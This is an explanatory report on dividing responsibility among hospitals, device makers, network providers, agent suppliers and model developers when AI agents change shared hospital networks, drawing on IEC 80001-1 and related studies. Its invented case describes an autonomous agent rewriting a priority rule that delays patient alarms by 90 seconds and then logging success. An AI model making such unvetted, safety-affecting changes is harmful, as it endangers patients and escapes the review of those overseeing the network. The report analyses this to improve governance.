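# Assigning responsibility when AI agents reconfigure infrastructure shared with safety-critical systems

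## Why responsibility becomes unclear on shared infrastructure

Shared infrastructure means networks, cloud services, telecoms or power systems that serve safety-critical and ordinary uses at once. A hospital's Wi-Fi, for example, typically carries alarms from bedside monitors along with email, payroll and visitors' web browsing, so a routine change made for email can harm a patient. In 2010 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, issued IEC 80001-1 to settle how hospitals, device makers and IT suppliers should divide responsibility for that risk. The IEC wrote it for networks that people manage, but AI agents now make some of the changes. That involves two more companies, the one that sells the agent and the one that trained its AI model.

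### How alarms and email came to share a network

Manufacturers once commonly sold patient monitoring as a closed system, with its own cables or radio channels between the bedside and the nurses' station. Hospitals gave this up because one network costs less to build and maintain than several, and because doctors wanted readings to appear in the electronic record without anyone copying them by hand. The introduction to the IEC standard *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2010) describes the resulting hospital networks as carrying everything from life-critical patient data, which needs immediate delivery, to corporate data and email that might contain viruses.

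*Analyzing medical device connectivity and its effect on cyber security* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with staff at 16 German hospitals. The university hospitals among them had an average of about 25,000 powered medical devices each, with a median of 3,600 on a network. These figures are now old, and the interviewees expected growth, especially in surgery, intensive care and radiology. Traditionally, a central IT department runs the desktop computers, while a medical-technology department and the manufacturers maintain the medical devices. Eleven of the 16 hospitals still kept the two departments separate and two had merged them, so the people who understood the network and the people who understood the devices usually worked for different managers.

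### How a correct change does harm

Devices on a network share settings and limited resources. For example, a wireless access point has a fixed amount of airtime, so a technician who lets the imaging department copy scans at full speed leaves less for every other device in range.

Priority settings determine which packets (the small units of data that networks carry) go first when a link is full. Moving video calls up the order moves other traffic down. An alarm message needs hardly any bandwidth, but if it reaches a full queue, the network equipment may discard it, and the monitor has to send it again. Common networking software waits longer before each new attempt. If the wait starts at one second and doubles every time, the monitor sends the sixth retry 63 seconds after the original message.

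Segmentation divides one physical network into several virtual ones, known as VLANs, so that an infected office laptop cannot reach an infusion pump. An engineer may reasonably move a wall socket into the printers' segment, but the change becomes a problem when a nurse plugs a monitor into that socket. Firewall rules, which block or allow particular kinds of traffic, cause similar trouble when a security team closes a channel that no office program uses, then discovers that the central monitoring station needs it. New firmware, the software inside the network equipment, may fix a security flaw but also change how access points hand a moving device from one to the next, and the radio in a ten-year-old monitor may not work properly after the change.

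In each example, the person who made the change would have tested it and found that it worked, since the scans copied quickly and the printer printed. The same thing happens on a larger scale in mobile networks. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report by an alliance of mobile operators, warns that optimising one part of a network may affect another part, or the service as a whole.

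### The gap between two sets of rules

Regulators have long overseen how medical devices are made and how clinical staff use them. In many countries, a manufacturer must show that it followed design and production rules before it can sell a device. Clinical staff need training and qualifications, and they follow procedures meant to protect patients. The IEC calls connecting the devices to a network "a less regulated area". An existing standard required manufacturers of medical electrical equipment to supply some information for network connection, and another covered the general running of IT services. Until 2010, no standard explained how to connect medical devices to IT networks without endangering patients.

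The drafters listed several problems. Hospitals left the network out of their clinical risk assessments, manufacturers gave network staff too little information or none, and many devices lacked security controls. Even when everyone cooperates, a medical device needs strict control over changes, while a cyberattack calls for quick ones. The practical reason for this conflict, according to Willing and colleagues, is that changing a device can require renewed certification, so patching one takes far more effort than patching an office computer.

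If a single manufacturer specifies a complete device that includes its own network, installing it according to the instructions falls outside IEC 80001-1, because one company has taken responsibility for the whole. The standard applies once somebody adds to that system or changes its configuration in a way the manufacturer did not specify. Such a change can leave a gap in responsibility, because the manufacturer's assurance no longer covers the system and someone else has to take over.

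### Four meanings of responsibility

"The network provider was responsible" can mean four different things, and people arguing after an accident often mean different ones.

Saying that a provider was responsible may mean that the provider did the task. The IEC uses "operator" in this narrow sense, for the person handling the equipment. It may also mean that the provider had to manage the risk by identifying beforehand what could go wrong, judging how likely and serious it was, putting controls in place, and accepting or rejecting the residual risk that remained. The party with this duty for a given risk is its risk owner. A third meaning is that the provider must answer for the outcome to patients, regulators or the public. Under IEC 80001-1, the body accountable for the use and maintenance of the network is usually the hospital, which can hire a contractor even to run its risk management.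 Finally, it may mean that the provider is liable, with a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The IEC kept legal requirements out of the standard's scope and mentioned liability as one of several factors to weigh when deciding which risks are acceptable.

One organization can hold all four duties, and a hospital whose own technician updates its own access points comes close. Outsourcing divides them among organizations, and contracts tend to cover liability most carefully because the most money is at stake there. A clause on who compensates whom gives both sides a reason to take care, but only a duty to manage the risk requires someone to check, before a change, whether a monitor depends on the setting.

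### What AI agents already change

Here, an AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and makes changes to infrastructure with little step-by-step human direction. Older automation follows rules that an engineer wrote in advance, such as switching to a specified link if another fails. An agent starts from a goal instead, so it can make a change that nobody foresaw. According to NGMN, an agent takes in alarms, fault tickets, settings and policies, reasons about them, and selects actions that serve an aim such as keeping delay at 15 milliseconds.

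Reconfiguring infrastructure means changing the settings that control how it carries traffic or runs programs, usually without physical changes. Microsoft's agent for its Azure cloud can work on virtual networks, load balancers (which spread requests across servers) and network security groups (the cloud's version of firewall rules).

Some agents act with much more autonomy than others. Telecom companies grade themselves on a scale from TM Forum, an industry association, that runs from Level 0 (manual operation) to Level 5 (full autonomy). In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of the operator Orange describes a progression in which software assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within set boundaries, and eventually coordinates work across the whole network. In a March 2026 TM Forum study, covered in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to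 Level 4 autonomous networks*, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The consultancy Accenture's assessment was lower, with 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum considers its own assessment tool too subjective, so the survey is best read as companies' opinions of themselves.

Some parts of these networks have automated faster. T-Mobile used its autonomous network to make around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026. Claims of Level 4 ("highly autonomous") operation generally rest on cases like this. An operator can have two scenarios validated at Level 4 and still be at Level 2 or 3 overall (Telecoms Tech News, *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*). The research firm TeckNexus follows 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. For the industry as a whole,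 *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes agents that analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and says that having them act without people is the longer-term ambition.

In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish drafting a change from "commit authority", the power to approve it for the live network. They grade delegation from C0, where people select and approve every substantive action, to C4, where the network governs itself. Fourteen of the fifteen language-model systems they profile are at C0 or C1, meaning they advise or propose. The exception is Confucius, which has been in production use for two years and is at C2. It handles routine tasks within guardrails and passes unusual cases to people.

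Vendors of office and campus networks, the kind of equipment hospitals buy, claim more. In September 2025, HPE's software could correct misconfigured ports and capacity problems by itself "with full IT oversight", according to THE Journal's *HPE Intros Agentic AI Enhancements to Mist Platform* (2025). By May 2026, HPE (2026) was advertising repairs "without human intervention", including fixing VLAN errors and tuning radio settings beyond preset ranges. The UK Ministry of Justice, the customer HPE named, reported about 75% fewer service-desk tickets and partly credited the product. Buyers choose how much the software does on its own, since HPE also offers it as a source of recommendations.

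Cisco (2026) announced agents "autonomously tuning RF, QoS, path, and control planes", where QoS (quality of service) means traffic priority. That wording calls for some caution because Cisco also said the feature makes recommendations and warned that many of the products were still in development. Söldner and Brinkmann (2026), in *Cisco expands AgenticOps with AI for network and security*, reported that the agents act after confirmation.

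Large cloud providers have made different choices about whether an agent needs approval before it acts. AWS lets its operations agent act on a customer's systems but promises that "nothing runs until you approve". Microsoft has deployed more than 1,300 agents on its own services and credits them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings for customers. In review mode the agent asks before it changes infrastructure, and in autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure, but a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode unless the customer selects otherwise.

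Agents still propose changes far more often than they make them unsupervised. But a hospital's contractor can already buy an agent that repairs routine Wi-Fi and wired-network faults on its own, and the case below requires little more than that.

### A fictional hospital

In the running example, which is invented, a hospital has 400 bedside monitors that send alarms to nurses over shared Wi-Fi. The hospital is the infrastructure owner because it controls the network and may permit or forbid changes to it. A contracted network provider maintains the Wi-Fi with an AI agent that makes 300 changes a day, roughly one every five minutes. The provider is the agent operator, the organization that runs the agent and gives it access. A software firm (the agent supplier) built the agent on a model from an AI laboratory (the model developer). If the alarms travelled over a public mobile network instead,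 the hospital would be only a dependent party, relying on infrastructure that others can change.

One night a doctor on a ward and a specialist at home keep losing sound and picture on a video call. The agent reads the call-quality data and finds video packets waiting behind other high-priority traffic. It rewrites the priority rule so that only recognised calling programs keep top priority. The call recovers, and the agent checks call quality again, logs a success and moves on to the next fault.

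The old rule had also put the monitors' alarms in the top queue. Now the alarms share a queue with ordinary traffic, which is heavy because several hundred laptops download updates overnight. Access points drop packets, the monitors wait longer before each retry, and alarms reach the nurses 90 seconds late. For a patient in cardiac arrest, that delay lowers the chance of survival.

An inquiry the next morning would find that each party had acted within its own remit.

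| Party | What it had done | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor manufacturer | Sold an approved device, with a document stating the network conditions it needs | How the network had changed since installation |
| Hospital | Hired a specialist provider and set targets for Wi-Fi uptime and call quality | That the priority rule had changed that night |
| Network provider | Reviewed the agent's priority changes for four weeks, approved them all, then let it make them alone | That the top queue also carried alarms |
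| Software firm | Built an agent that fixes poor calls, and advised customers to review its work until they trusted it | That this customer's Wi-Fi served patient monitors |
| AI laboratory | Trained a general-purpose model and licensed it to the software firm | That anyone was using it on a hospital network |

The agent clearly did the task, using access that the provider had granted. The hospital will have to answer to the patient and the family, and lawyers can dispute who pays. It is harder to say who should have prevented the delayed alarm. Several of the five parties could have managed the risk that a change in traffic priority would delay an alarm, but nobody had that job.

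## How the medical network standard divides the risk

IEC 80001-1:2010 makes the hospital responsible for the risk of combining medical devices with its network, because the hospital controls the combination. Parties that know a component must give the hospital information about it. IEC standards are recommendations for international use, so "must" describes what an organization has to do to comply. A hospital may ignore the standard unless a national rule or a contract makes it binding.

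### Why the hospital owns the combined risk

The idea for the standard came from a gap in the powers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. *Getting Started with IEC 80001* (Cooper, David and Eagles, 2011) includes an account of this by Brian Fitzgerald, then an FDA official. After a cluster of reports of cyberattacks on hospitals in 2003 and 2004, the FDA planned guidance for both the makers and the users of devices. Its lawyers objected that the agency did not regulate users. Guidance for manufacturers alone would achieve little at the point of use, where Fitzgerald thought devices were most at risk.

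At conferences throughout 2005, Fitzgerald found that hospitals' IT and biomedical departments often reported through different channels, much as Willing and colleagues later found in Germany. "No amount of FDA regulation could fix that," Fitzgerald wrote. In December 2005, Fitzgerald asked a group of manufacturers, network specialists and biomedical staff whether a standard could make the two departments work together by having them exchange risk information. The drafting team first met in January 2007.

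Manufacturers had their own reason to want hospitals involved. Charles Sidebottom, secretary of the IEC subcommittee that worked on the standard, explains in the same book that a manufacturer can foresee some risks and supply tools for managing them. But the hospital builds and runs its network as it sees fit, and the manufacturer can offer only safety information for some of the resulting risks.

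In their book, Cooper and colleagues describe a hospital that routinely used wireless infusion pumps. When updates to the pumps' drug libraries were sent wirelessly, the whole wireless network failed for more than a day. Secondary alarms stopped getting through, and staff responded late. The pumps and the network had each been adequate until the hospital combined them. The case is anecdotal, and they concede that published patient-safety incidents tied directly to network failure are hard to find.

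The drawback of this arrangement is that it places the risk on the hospital, which may know less about the equipment than any of the suppliers. The hospital can manage the combination only if the suppliers tell it enough about their products.

### What each party must do

The IEC calls the accountable body the responsible organization. Its network is a medical IT-network, meaning an IT network that includes at least one medical device. The responsible organization can be a hospital, a private clinician or a telehealth company. When a patient uses a monitor at home under a clinic's instructions, the clinic is the responsible organization. The responsible organization keeps the risk of connecting medical devices to the network, including any risk that remains after its controls.

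It also decides where the medical IT-network begins and ends, which matters a great deal on shared infrastructure. If a hospital includes the monitors and the central station but leaves out the office Wi-Fi that carries the alarms, nobody will analyse the queue in which those alarms wait.

Top management, the people who run the hospital, must approve a policy for managing network risk and the criteria for acceptable risk. They must also provide resources and qualified staff, and appoint the risk manager. The information they must give the risk manager is mostly internal, such as how much delay the hospital will tolerate and how to weigh patient safety against the hospital's other aims. Management keeps the decision about which risks to accept. A network provider is badly placed to make that decision because it does not treat the patients.

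The IEC calls the risk manager the most important of the appointed roles. This person must ensure that risk management takes place when the hospital plans a connection, when the network goes into use, and whenever someone changes it. The work includes collecting information from suppliers and reporting to top management, a duty the IEC states explicitly in the 2021 edition.

An outside contractor that takes the role is accountable for the risk management, but the hospital is still accountable for the network. A contractor that also runs the network would be judging the safety of its own work, so the hospital would do well to keep final approval.

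An unnamed US healthcare system, writing in Cooper and colleagues' book, welcomed the role because medical systems "often fly under the IT radar". It was less keen on the risk management file, the set of records the standard requires. It thought IT departments already had better systems for recording changes and that a separate file would be a step backwards.

The device manufacturer manages the device's own risks during design and production under a separate standard, ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Pathways, technology and the patient* (MacMahon and Richardson, 2023) lists what the manufacturer must document, including the device's intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and known hazards in both normal and fault conditions. The manufacturer must then give the hospital the information needed to connect the device safely. If a monitor freezes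 after a brief loss of signal that its own specification allows, the manufacturer is responsible for that risk.

This duty to inform added little to what manufacturers already had to do. According to Sidebottom, it matches the existing product-safety standard IEC 60601-1 and places "no extra burden" on them. MacMahon and Richardson agree, and say the new demand falls on the hospital, which now has to gather the information and use it. Adding so little for manufacturers probably made the standard easier for them to accept. It also means that a hospital that found the old documents inadequate could not rely on the new standard alone to improve them.

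Providers of other IT supply everything on the network that is not a medical device, such as switches, servers and ordinary software. They must provide technical descriptions and manuals, and disclose the network characteristics their products need and any known incompatibilities and restrictions. Medical-device regulators do not generally examine these products, and IEC 80001-1 does not give their makers a risk process equivalent to ISO 14971. A provider is responsible only for the ordinary quality of its product and any further risk it has agreed to take.

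The fictional hospital's network provider belongs in this group, but the list suits a company that sells equipment better than one that changes settings every day, which needs to receive information as well as give it. The provider needed the hospital to tell it that the top queue carried alarms. No manual it could have handed over would have prevented the late alarm. Under the 2010 edition, the hospital's duty to share that information belongs in a responsibility agreement.

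### What the hospital has to protect

The hospital manages risks to three key properties. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury to people, or of damage to property or the environment. Effectiveness is the ability to produce the intended result for the patient and the hospital. Data and systems security is a working state in which data and systems are reasonably protected against loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

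Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, as in ISO 14971, but the IEC widened the meaning of harm to include reduced effectiveness and breaches of security. A 90-second alarm delay in the fictional hospital therefore counts as harm even if every patient is well, because the monitoring system has failed to do what the hospital bought it for. Under this definition, a risk manager should record such a problem without waiting for an injury.

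The three properties can conflict. For instance, closing a network channel that a monitor uses may improve security but reduces effectiveness and perhaps safety. The 2021 edition includes a note that organizations should balance risk across the properties where practical. Neither the note nor the definitions rank one property above another, so the hospital has to decide how to balance them.

The IEC also left hospitals to set their own level of acceptable risk. Two hospitals could both comply even if one accepted a 30-second alarm delay once a month and the other rejected it. Compliance is evidence that a hospital followed a process for deciding, so anyone judging an arrangement still has to look at the criteria the hospital used.

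The standard does not address legal requirements, and complying with it has limited legal effect. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that advises device makers and operators, notes that the standard is not harmonized. Under EU law, a product that meets a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. IEC 80001-1 represents the state of the art, but complying with it creates no such presumption. Some laws impose related duties anyway. A German ordinance allows operators to use connected medical devices only if the devices are suitable for that combination, taking account of the safety of patients and staff.

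### One monitor, from purchase to live use

The 2010 edition applies once a hospital has acquired a device and is considering connecting it. That is rather late, because a hospital has the most power to demand information before it pays. The 2021 edition applies from acquisition.

Suppose the fictional hospital had followed the standard with its bedside monitors. The maker's accompanying documents should explain how to connect a monitor, how it sends information, and the minimum network characteristics it needs for its intended use. They should also warn of hazardous situations that could result if the network fails or slows down, or if someone misuses the connection or the data. For these monitors, the documents might require the network to deliver alarms within five seconds and warn that congestion could delay them. An annex to the 2021 edition has a more detailed template, with entries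 for network ports and protocols, data flows, malware protection and user access.

The hospital then has to analyse the risk on its own network. A 2012 IEC guide breaks this work into ten steps, all of which a hospital should finish before a new medical IT-network goes live or an existing one is changed. The steps assume that the hospital has already done its planning and has its policies and people in place. The guide's examples include wireless monitoring of a patient in transit, remote intensive care, and an ultrasound machine with a vulnerable operating system.

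Steps 1 to 5 establish how large the risk is. With invented figures, they might go as follows:

1. Identify the hazard and the situation that exposes someone to it. An alarm arrives late while nurses are relying on the network to alert them.
2. Identify causes. Overnight laptop updates fill the queue at an access point.
3. Work out the consequence and its severity. Nurses reach a patient in cardiac arrest too late, and the patient dies.
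4. Estimate the probability. Engineers expect long delays about once a week, and a small fraction of them would coincide with an arrest.
5. Compare the result with the hospital's criteria. The risk is too high.

In step 6, the team proposes controls and estimates the risk again. One control is a rule that puts alarms in the top queue on every access point. It leaves the severity unchanged, since a late response to an arrest is as dangerous as before, but it makes the delay much less likely. The team puts the rule in place (step 7) and verifies it (step 8), perhaps by sending test alarms while several hundred laptops download updates.

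In Step 9, the team looks for new risks that the controls have created. In this case, patients now depend on a priority setting that a technician could edit for an unrelated reason. The team might respond by labelling the rule in the network's configuration, naming the monitors in the network documentation, and telling everyone who can change the rule that patients depend on it. Any of these would have given the network provider a chance to prevent the late alarm in the example.

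In the last step, the hospital weighs the overall residual risk against the benefit of monitoring over shared Wi-Fi. Access points can still fail, and radio interference can still block a signal. The manufacturer can advise, and the network provider may have done most of the testing, but the hospital decides whether to accept the remaining risk or keep the monitors off the network.

The hospital must keep monitoring the network after go-live. Each later change needs its own risk management unless a change permit already covers it. A change permit is a document that allows a specified type of change within set limits.

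### The responsibility agreement

A responsibility agreement is one or more documents that together fully define the responsibilities of all relevant parties. It may, but need not, be a contract. It is mainly useful when several independent organizations each control part of a system, or when the standard documents leave out something the hospital needs to know. A hospital that runs its own network and has good documents from its suppliers has less need of one.

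According to Sidebottom's summary of the 2010 edition, an agreement covers at least which risk management activities it applies to, what information the hospital needs to carry them out, and who does what when something potentially harmful happens. Some of that information may be technical detail the manufacturer considers sensitive, so the parties may need special arrangements for access.

ISO and the IEC added a 15-page guide, ISO/TR 80001-2-6, in 2014 and withdrew it on 9 December 2024. Its method is still useful. Before drafting an agreement, a hospital's leaders should accept responsibility, and the hospital should approve its criteria for acceptable risk, assign qualified staff and appoint a risk manager. This order makes sense because a hospital must decide what risk it will accept before it can tell a supplier what to achieve. The agreement should cover the whole life of the network,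 including how the parties keep their information up to date.

The guide's first example is an upgrade to antivirus software or a bug fix for a network switch. Someone has to find out which medical devices the upgrade could affect, which takes either detailed engineering knowledge of each component or help from its manufacturer. Whoever does this should then check the affected systems against the new version. Wherever feasible, there should be a tested plan for going back to the old version. The agreement specifies how this work begins, who notifies whom, when and with what information, and how the recipients must respond.

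In the other example, clinical staff want to connect a device to the general network, perhaps to send alarms to nurses' handsets or program infusion pumps remotely. The danger is that they connect it before the people responsible for the other clinical systems know about it. An agreement involves those people from the planning stage. According to the guide, all parties must be explicitly aware of their responsibilities and accept them. In the fictional hospital, the software firm and the AI laboratory could not have accepted any responsibility for the monitors because neither knew the monitors were there.

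#### Two parties or many

The guide distinguishes bilateral agreements from multilateral ones. Under bilateral agreements, the hospital signs separately with each supplier. This makes negotiation simpler and lets a manufacturer disclose technical details in confidence without showing them to its competitors, but every message between suppliers has to pass through the hospital. With 30 device makers and one network provider, the hospital would have 31 agreements, and the provider would see only its own. Someone at the hospital would have to extract the network conditions from the other 30 and add them to the provider's agreement.

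A multilateral agreement puts everyone's duties in one document, so the monitor maker can see who will warn it of a firmware change and the provider can see what the monitor needs. But more parties have to agree on the text and on each revision. For a network that changes often, a reasonable compromise is one shared document for network conditions and notifications, with separate two-party agreements for prices and confidential details.

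#### The chart of roles

An annex to the guide contains a RACI chart, a common management tool that lists tasks in rows and parties in columns. Parties marked R (responsible) do the task. By convention, each task has exactly one party marked A (accountable), which answers for the task and approves the result. Parties marked C (consulted) give advice beforehand, and those marked I (informed) are told the outcome.

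The following chart is an invented one for changes to the fictional hospital's Wi-Fi.

| Task | Hospital management | Risk manager | Monitor manufacturer | Network provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the longest acceptable alarm delay | A | R | C | I |
| State the network conditions a monitor needs | I | C | A, R | I |
| Tell the network provider which settings protect alarms | I | A, R | C | C |
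| Check whether a change could affect monitors | I | A | C | R |
| Make the change, and reverse it if it fails | I | C | I | A, R |
| Accept the residual risk | A | R | I | I |

The third and fourth rows were missing on the night of the late alarm. Writing them down also shows that one depends on the other, because the provider cannot check for effects on monitors until the risk manager has told it which settings matter.

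A RACI chart does not cover liability, so a contract still has to deal with compensation. A chart can also assign a task to a party that lacks the access or knowledge to perform it. For each R, the people drawing up the agreement should ask what that party would need to see and which other row covers providing it.

### When one manufacturer takes the whole network

The 2010 edition exempts a complete system from one manufacturer because whoever controls a system owns its risk. A maker that sells monitors, access points and a central station as one medical device has already managed the risk of combining them. If the hospital then routes visitors' Wi-Fi through the same access points without the maker's approval, it has created a new combination and owns that risk.

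The exemption lets hospitals choose to pay one company to take responsibility for all the risk. They then need a separate network, of the kind hospitals gave up to save money, and depend on the maker for every change.

According to the Johner Institute, the 2021 edition drops the exemption, so a hospital applying that edition can no longer use it to leave a packaged system out of its risk management. The manufacturer still has duties for the device. The institute adds that more manufacturers now run health IT systems for hospitals or patients, which also makes them operators under German law.

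### What the 2021 edition changed

The second edition, which replaced the first in September 2021, has a new structure that follows ISO 31000, a general risk management guideline for organizations of any kind. It sets out a page of principles, then a framework for running risk management within an organization, and then the process for analysing, evaluating and controlling risks. A hospital that already manages financial or operational risks this way can adapt its existing process.

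The standard's scope also widened. It used to cover medical IT-networks, and now covers connecting a health IT system within a health IT infrastructure. A health IT system is a set of interacting elements that supports a particular health purpose, such as patient monitoring. The infrastructure is the wider set of IT assets available to the organization, including networks, computers, cloud services and data. The Johner Institute says it also includes people's capabilities and intangible assets such as reputation. A network no longer needs to contain a medical device to fall under the standard, so the standard can apply to a hospital's electronic records alone. According to the introduction, third parties may operate parts of this infrastructure.

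The new text is clearer than the old about outsourcing. The healthcare organization stays accountable for the risk management process but may assign responsibility for the work to another organization, such as its infrastructure provider. The fictional hospital could therefore assign the network provider to manage the risk of late alarms, and the provider would be the risk owner in the everyday sense. If the provider managed that risk badly, the hospital would still be accountable for having a process that let this happen.

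The IEC also requires top management to authorise deployment, appoint a qualified "health IT risk manager", and make sure that staff know their roles. The risk manager must be among the people who approve risk documents. The organization must keep a list of the assets that form part of a health IT system or interface with it, and an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe). It must also set up ways to share information with outside parties and collect it from them, which is the duty closest to what the network provider lacked.

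Only one sentence of the framework still covers the responsibility agreement. Where organizations share responsibility for risk management, the details "will be recorded" in such an agreement. The framework uses "shall" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommendations, but gives "will" no special meaning. A hospital could therefore argue that the sentence describes normal practice without requiring it. Anyone who wants an agreement should make it a condition of the contract.

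The Johner Institute finds many requirements in the 2021 edition too banal, too abstract or too complicated, and says older editions were much more helpful. One clause on operation depends on an earlier clause, which depends on another, so a reader has to work backwards to find out what to do. A requirement to "ensure a communication mechanism" gives an auditor little to check. The institute sells advice on such matters, so it has some interest in finding the text difficult, but the examples are specific and the criticism seems fair.

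Hospitals must reportedly rate risks with a matrix and assume the most likely case. Most late alarms do no lasting damage, because most alarms do not signal a cardiac arrest. A team that rates only the most likely outcome could score the delay as minor and miss the rare death. It would be safer to assess a late alarm for a cardiac arrest as a separate scenario, with its own severity and probability.

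### The seven roles of ISO 81001-1

The 2021 edition takes most of its vocabulary from ISO 81001-1, a companion standard published the same year. ISO 81001-1 covers health software and health IT systems from first design to disposal and defines seven roles. MacMahon and Richardson describe these roles as sharing responsibility across the life of a system. The last column of the table below applies the roles to the fictional hospital's monitors.

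| Role | Duty | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Top management | Directs the healthcare organization and is accountable overall | Hospital executives |
| System owner | Ensures that the system meets the organization's needs | Head of medical technology |
| Developer | Designs, releases and maintains the system | Monitor manufacturer |
| Integrator | Installs and configures it, and connects it to other systems | Manufacturer and network provider |
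| Implementer | Fits it into clinical work and trains staff | Hospital's nursing educators |
| Administrator | Keeps it running, protected and within its design requirements | Medical-technology staff for monitors, network provider for Wi-Fi |
| User | Uses it in clinical care | Nurses |

The roles follow tasks rather than types of company, so one organization can hold several of them. The five parties in the 2010 edition were a poorer fit for a firm that both supplies a system and runs it every day. Splitting one role is riskier than combining several. In the table, two administrators each look after their own part, and the hospital has to assign one of them to check that the parts still work together.

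ISO 81001-1 emphasizes the handovers between roles. The developer must give the system owner enough information to judge whether the product is suitable and safe, but the owner makes the final judgment. The integrator reports the hazards it found while connecting the system, along with a plan for reducing them. The implementer then tells the people who will run the system what they must do to keep it safe. In the fictional hospital, a note that alarms depend on the top queue would belong in that last handover. But the handovers follow the life of a single system, and a network provider that arrives years later to run infrastructure that dozens of systems depend on may not take part in any of them.

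### What is still in force

The 2021 edition remains current, and the IEC lists no amendment to it. The committee intends to leave the text unchanged until the stability date of 2028, when it will confirm, amend, replace or withdraw the standard.

Three of the guides supporting the standard are no longer in force. The IEC's general implementation guide for hospitals ceased to be in force after April 2024. ISO's 2015 guide to help hospitals assess their own compliance was withdrawn in December 2024, on the same day as the guide on responsibility agreements. MacMahon and Richardson reported in 2023 that several of the technical reports were under revision, but the catalogue entry for the guide on agreements lists no successor. Catalogues can be out of date, and Australia's digital health agency has continued to list the IEC guide as active. A hospital that cites the IEC guide in a contract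 should give the 2014 date and copy the parts it needs into the contract.

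## What happened when hospitals applied the standard

Hospitals that worked through IEC 80001-1 usually found risks they had missed, but there is little sign that many hospitals tried. Most of the evidence comes from pilot projects, a small national survey in Ireland and one trial in Austria. England has much larger figures for two related standards that have some legal backing, and those figures help show how much difference a legal duty makes.

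### Pilot projects

After a patient-safety incident, a Canadian long-term care hospital applied the standard while connecting a system that sends alarms to staff. *Risk Management Process for Physiological Monitors on a Medical IT Network* (Fitzgerald, 2017) reviews this and other early projects. The Canadian team found several risks, including in staffing, usability and running costs, and reported substantial savings.

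In Germany, researchers applied the process to a chain of intensive-care devices in a test environment. They found eleven risks that could affect patients and dealt with all of them. They thought the extra work was worthwhile and advised other hospitals to start with small projects. A large teaching hospital in Dublin used the standard to assess its network. The hospital got a clearer view of its duties and the resources it needed, but staff found the standard's language hard to apply to healthcare.

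These projects had favourable conditions, because the people who ran them had already chosen to use the standard and two of the three covered a single system. Finding eleven risks also does not show that harm was prevented, which would take a much longer study to measure.

### The Irish survey

Fitzgerald, then a master's student at Trinity College Dublin, wanted to know how far the standard had spread in Ireland. In April and May 2017, 90 IT and clinical engineering professionals at acute hospitals received an online questionnaire. Only about 24 (27%) replied, and roughly two thirds of those were clinical engineers, who look after medical devices.

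Almost all of them (96%) said their hospital had medical devices on an IT network, but only 18% knew what a medical IT-network was. About a third were unaware of IEC 80001-1. None reported that their hospital had assessed its conformity with the standard.

Fitzgerald also gave respondents a list of ten possible obstacles. The top three were poor knowledge of the standard, unclear roles and responsibilities, and governance of the network. One respondent described relations between IT and clinical engineering as "very much a 'Them and US' scenario", with constant argument over which cable marks the end of one department's responsibility. Another controlled some of the risk by using VLANs to separate medical traffic from business traffic, but had never read the standards and did not know whether they allowed this.

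With so few replies, each person accounts for about four percentage points. People who knew about the subject may also have been more likely to answer, in which case awareness among all 90 was even lower. The survey left out risk managers and chief executives, who have the main duties under the standard. Fitzgerald concludes that no respondent had used the standard. This goes slightly too far, because the question was about self-assessment and a hospital could follow parts of the standard without auditing itself.

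Fitzgerald then asked seven managers from three children's hospitals to try ISO's self-assessment guide. Most (83%) found its assessment model extremely difficult to use. Fitzgerald moved the questions into a spreadsheet that showed each one beside its purpose and guidance, and 83% then found the model extremely easy. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and some managers were judging a colleague's work. The spreadsheet also covered only four of the guide's 14 processes. But Fitzgerald had not changed the wording, so poor layout was probably a large part of the problem.

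### A trial in one Austrian hospital

Richter and Ammenwerth went further in *IT risk management for medical devices in hospital IT networks* (BMJ Health & Care Informatics, 2023) and wrote what they call a "cookbook" for the standard. They interviewed 22 experts from German-speaking countries, 20 of them in writing, about the dangers of connecting devices and what hospitals should do. The interviews produced 51 measures (things to do) and 19 indicators (ways to check the effect). In a second round, 13 of the experts rated each item from 1 to 4. The researchers kept items that averaged at least 2.5, which left 49 measures and 18 indicators.

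The researchers tested the catalogue for three months at a 325-bed Austrian hospital that had 17 medical devices on its network and no risk management under IEC 80001-1. The heads of IT and medical technology and a project manager chose the items relevant to their hospital and followed the instructions. They put 38 of the 49 measures (78%) in place and used four indicators. The hospital did not try to implement everything, so the other 11 measures were not necessarily failures. Staff rated most of the work low in complexity.

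This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to comply and does not know where to start. But 17 devices is few compared with the thousands on some German university hospitals' networks. The three people who did the work also graded it, and they judged whether they could follow the instructions, not whether alarms became more reliable. Richter and Ammenwerth acknowledge that the links between their measures and indicators rest on expert opinion, and that other hospitals need to test the catalogue. A scholarship from TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, paid for part of the research.

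Language was a further obstacle. When the study appeared, many German-speaking hospitals still relied on a translation of the 2010 edition, and most of the supporting guides did not exist in German. The catalogue is free and 81 pages long, but it is available only in German.

### Ownership of connected devices

Unclear ownership was still a problem in 2026. Digital Health Insights' *Medical device insecurity still plagues hospitals in 2026* (2026) covers a survey of security chiefs at North American hospitals. A third named unclear ownership, fragmented responsibility and weak coordination between departments as the greatest obstacle to securing connected medical devices, while only 15% blamed limitations in their tools.

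In many of these hospitals, clinical engineers buy and maintain the devices, technicians manage repairs and suppliers' access, IT runs the network, and a security team looks for weaknesses, but nobody is responsible for the whole system. Respondents also complained that suppliers' technicians changed settings during service visits without a security review. The fictional hospital's late alarm began with a similar unreviewed change.

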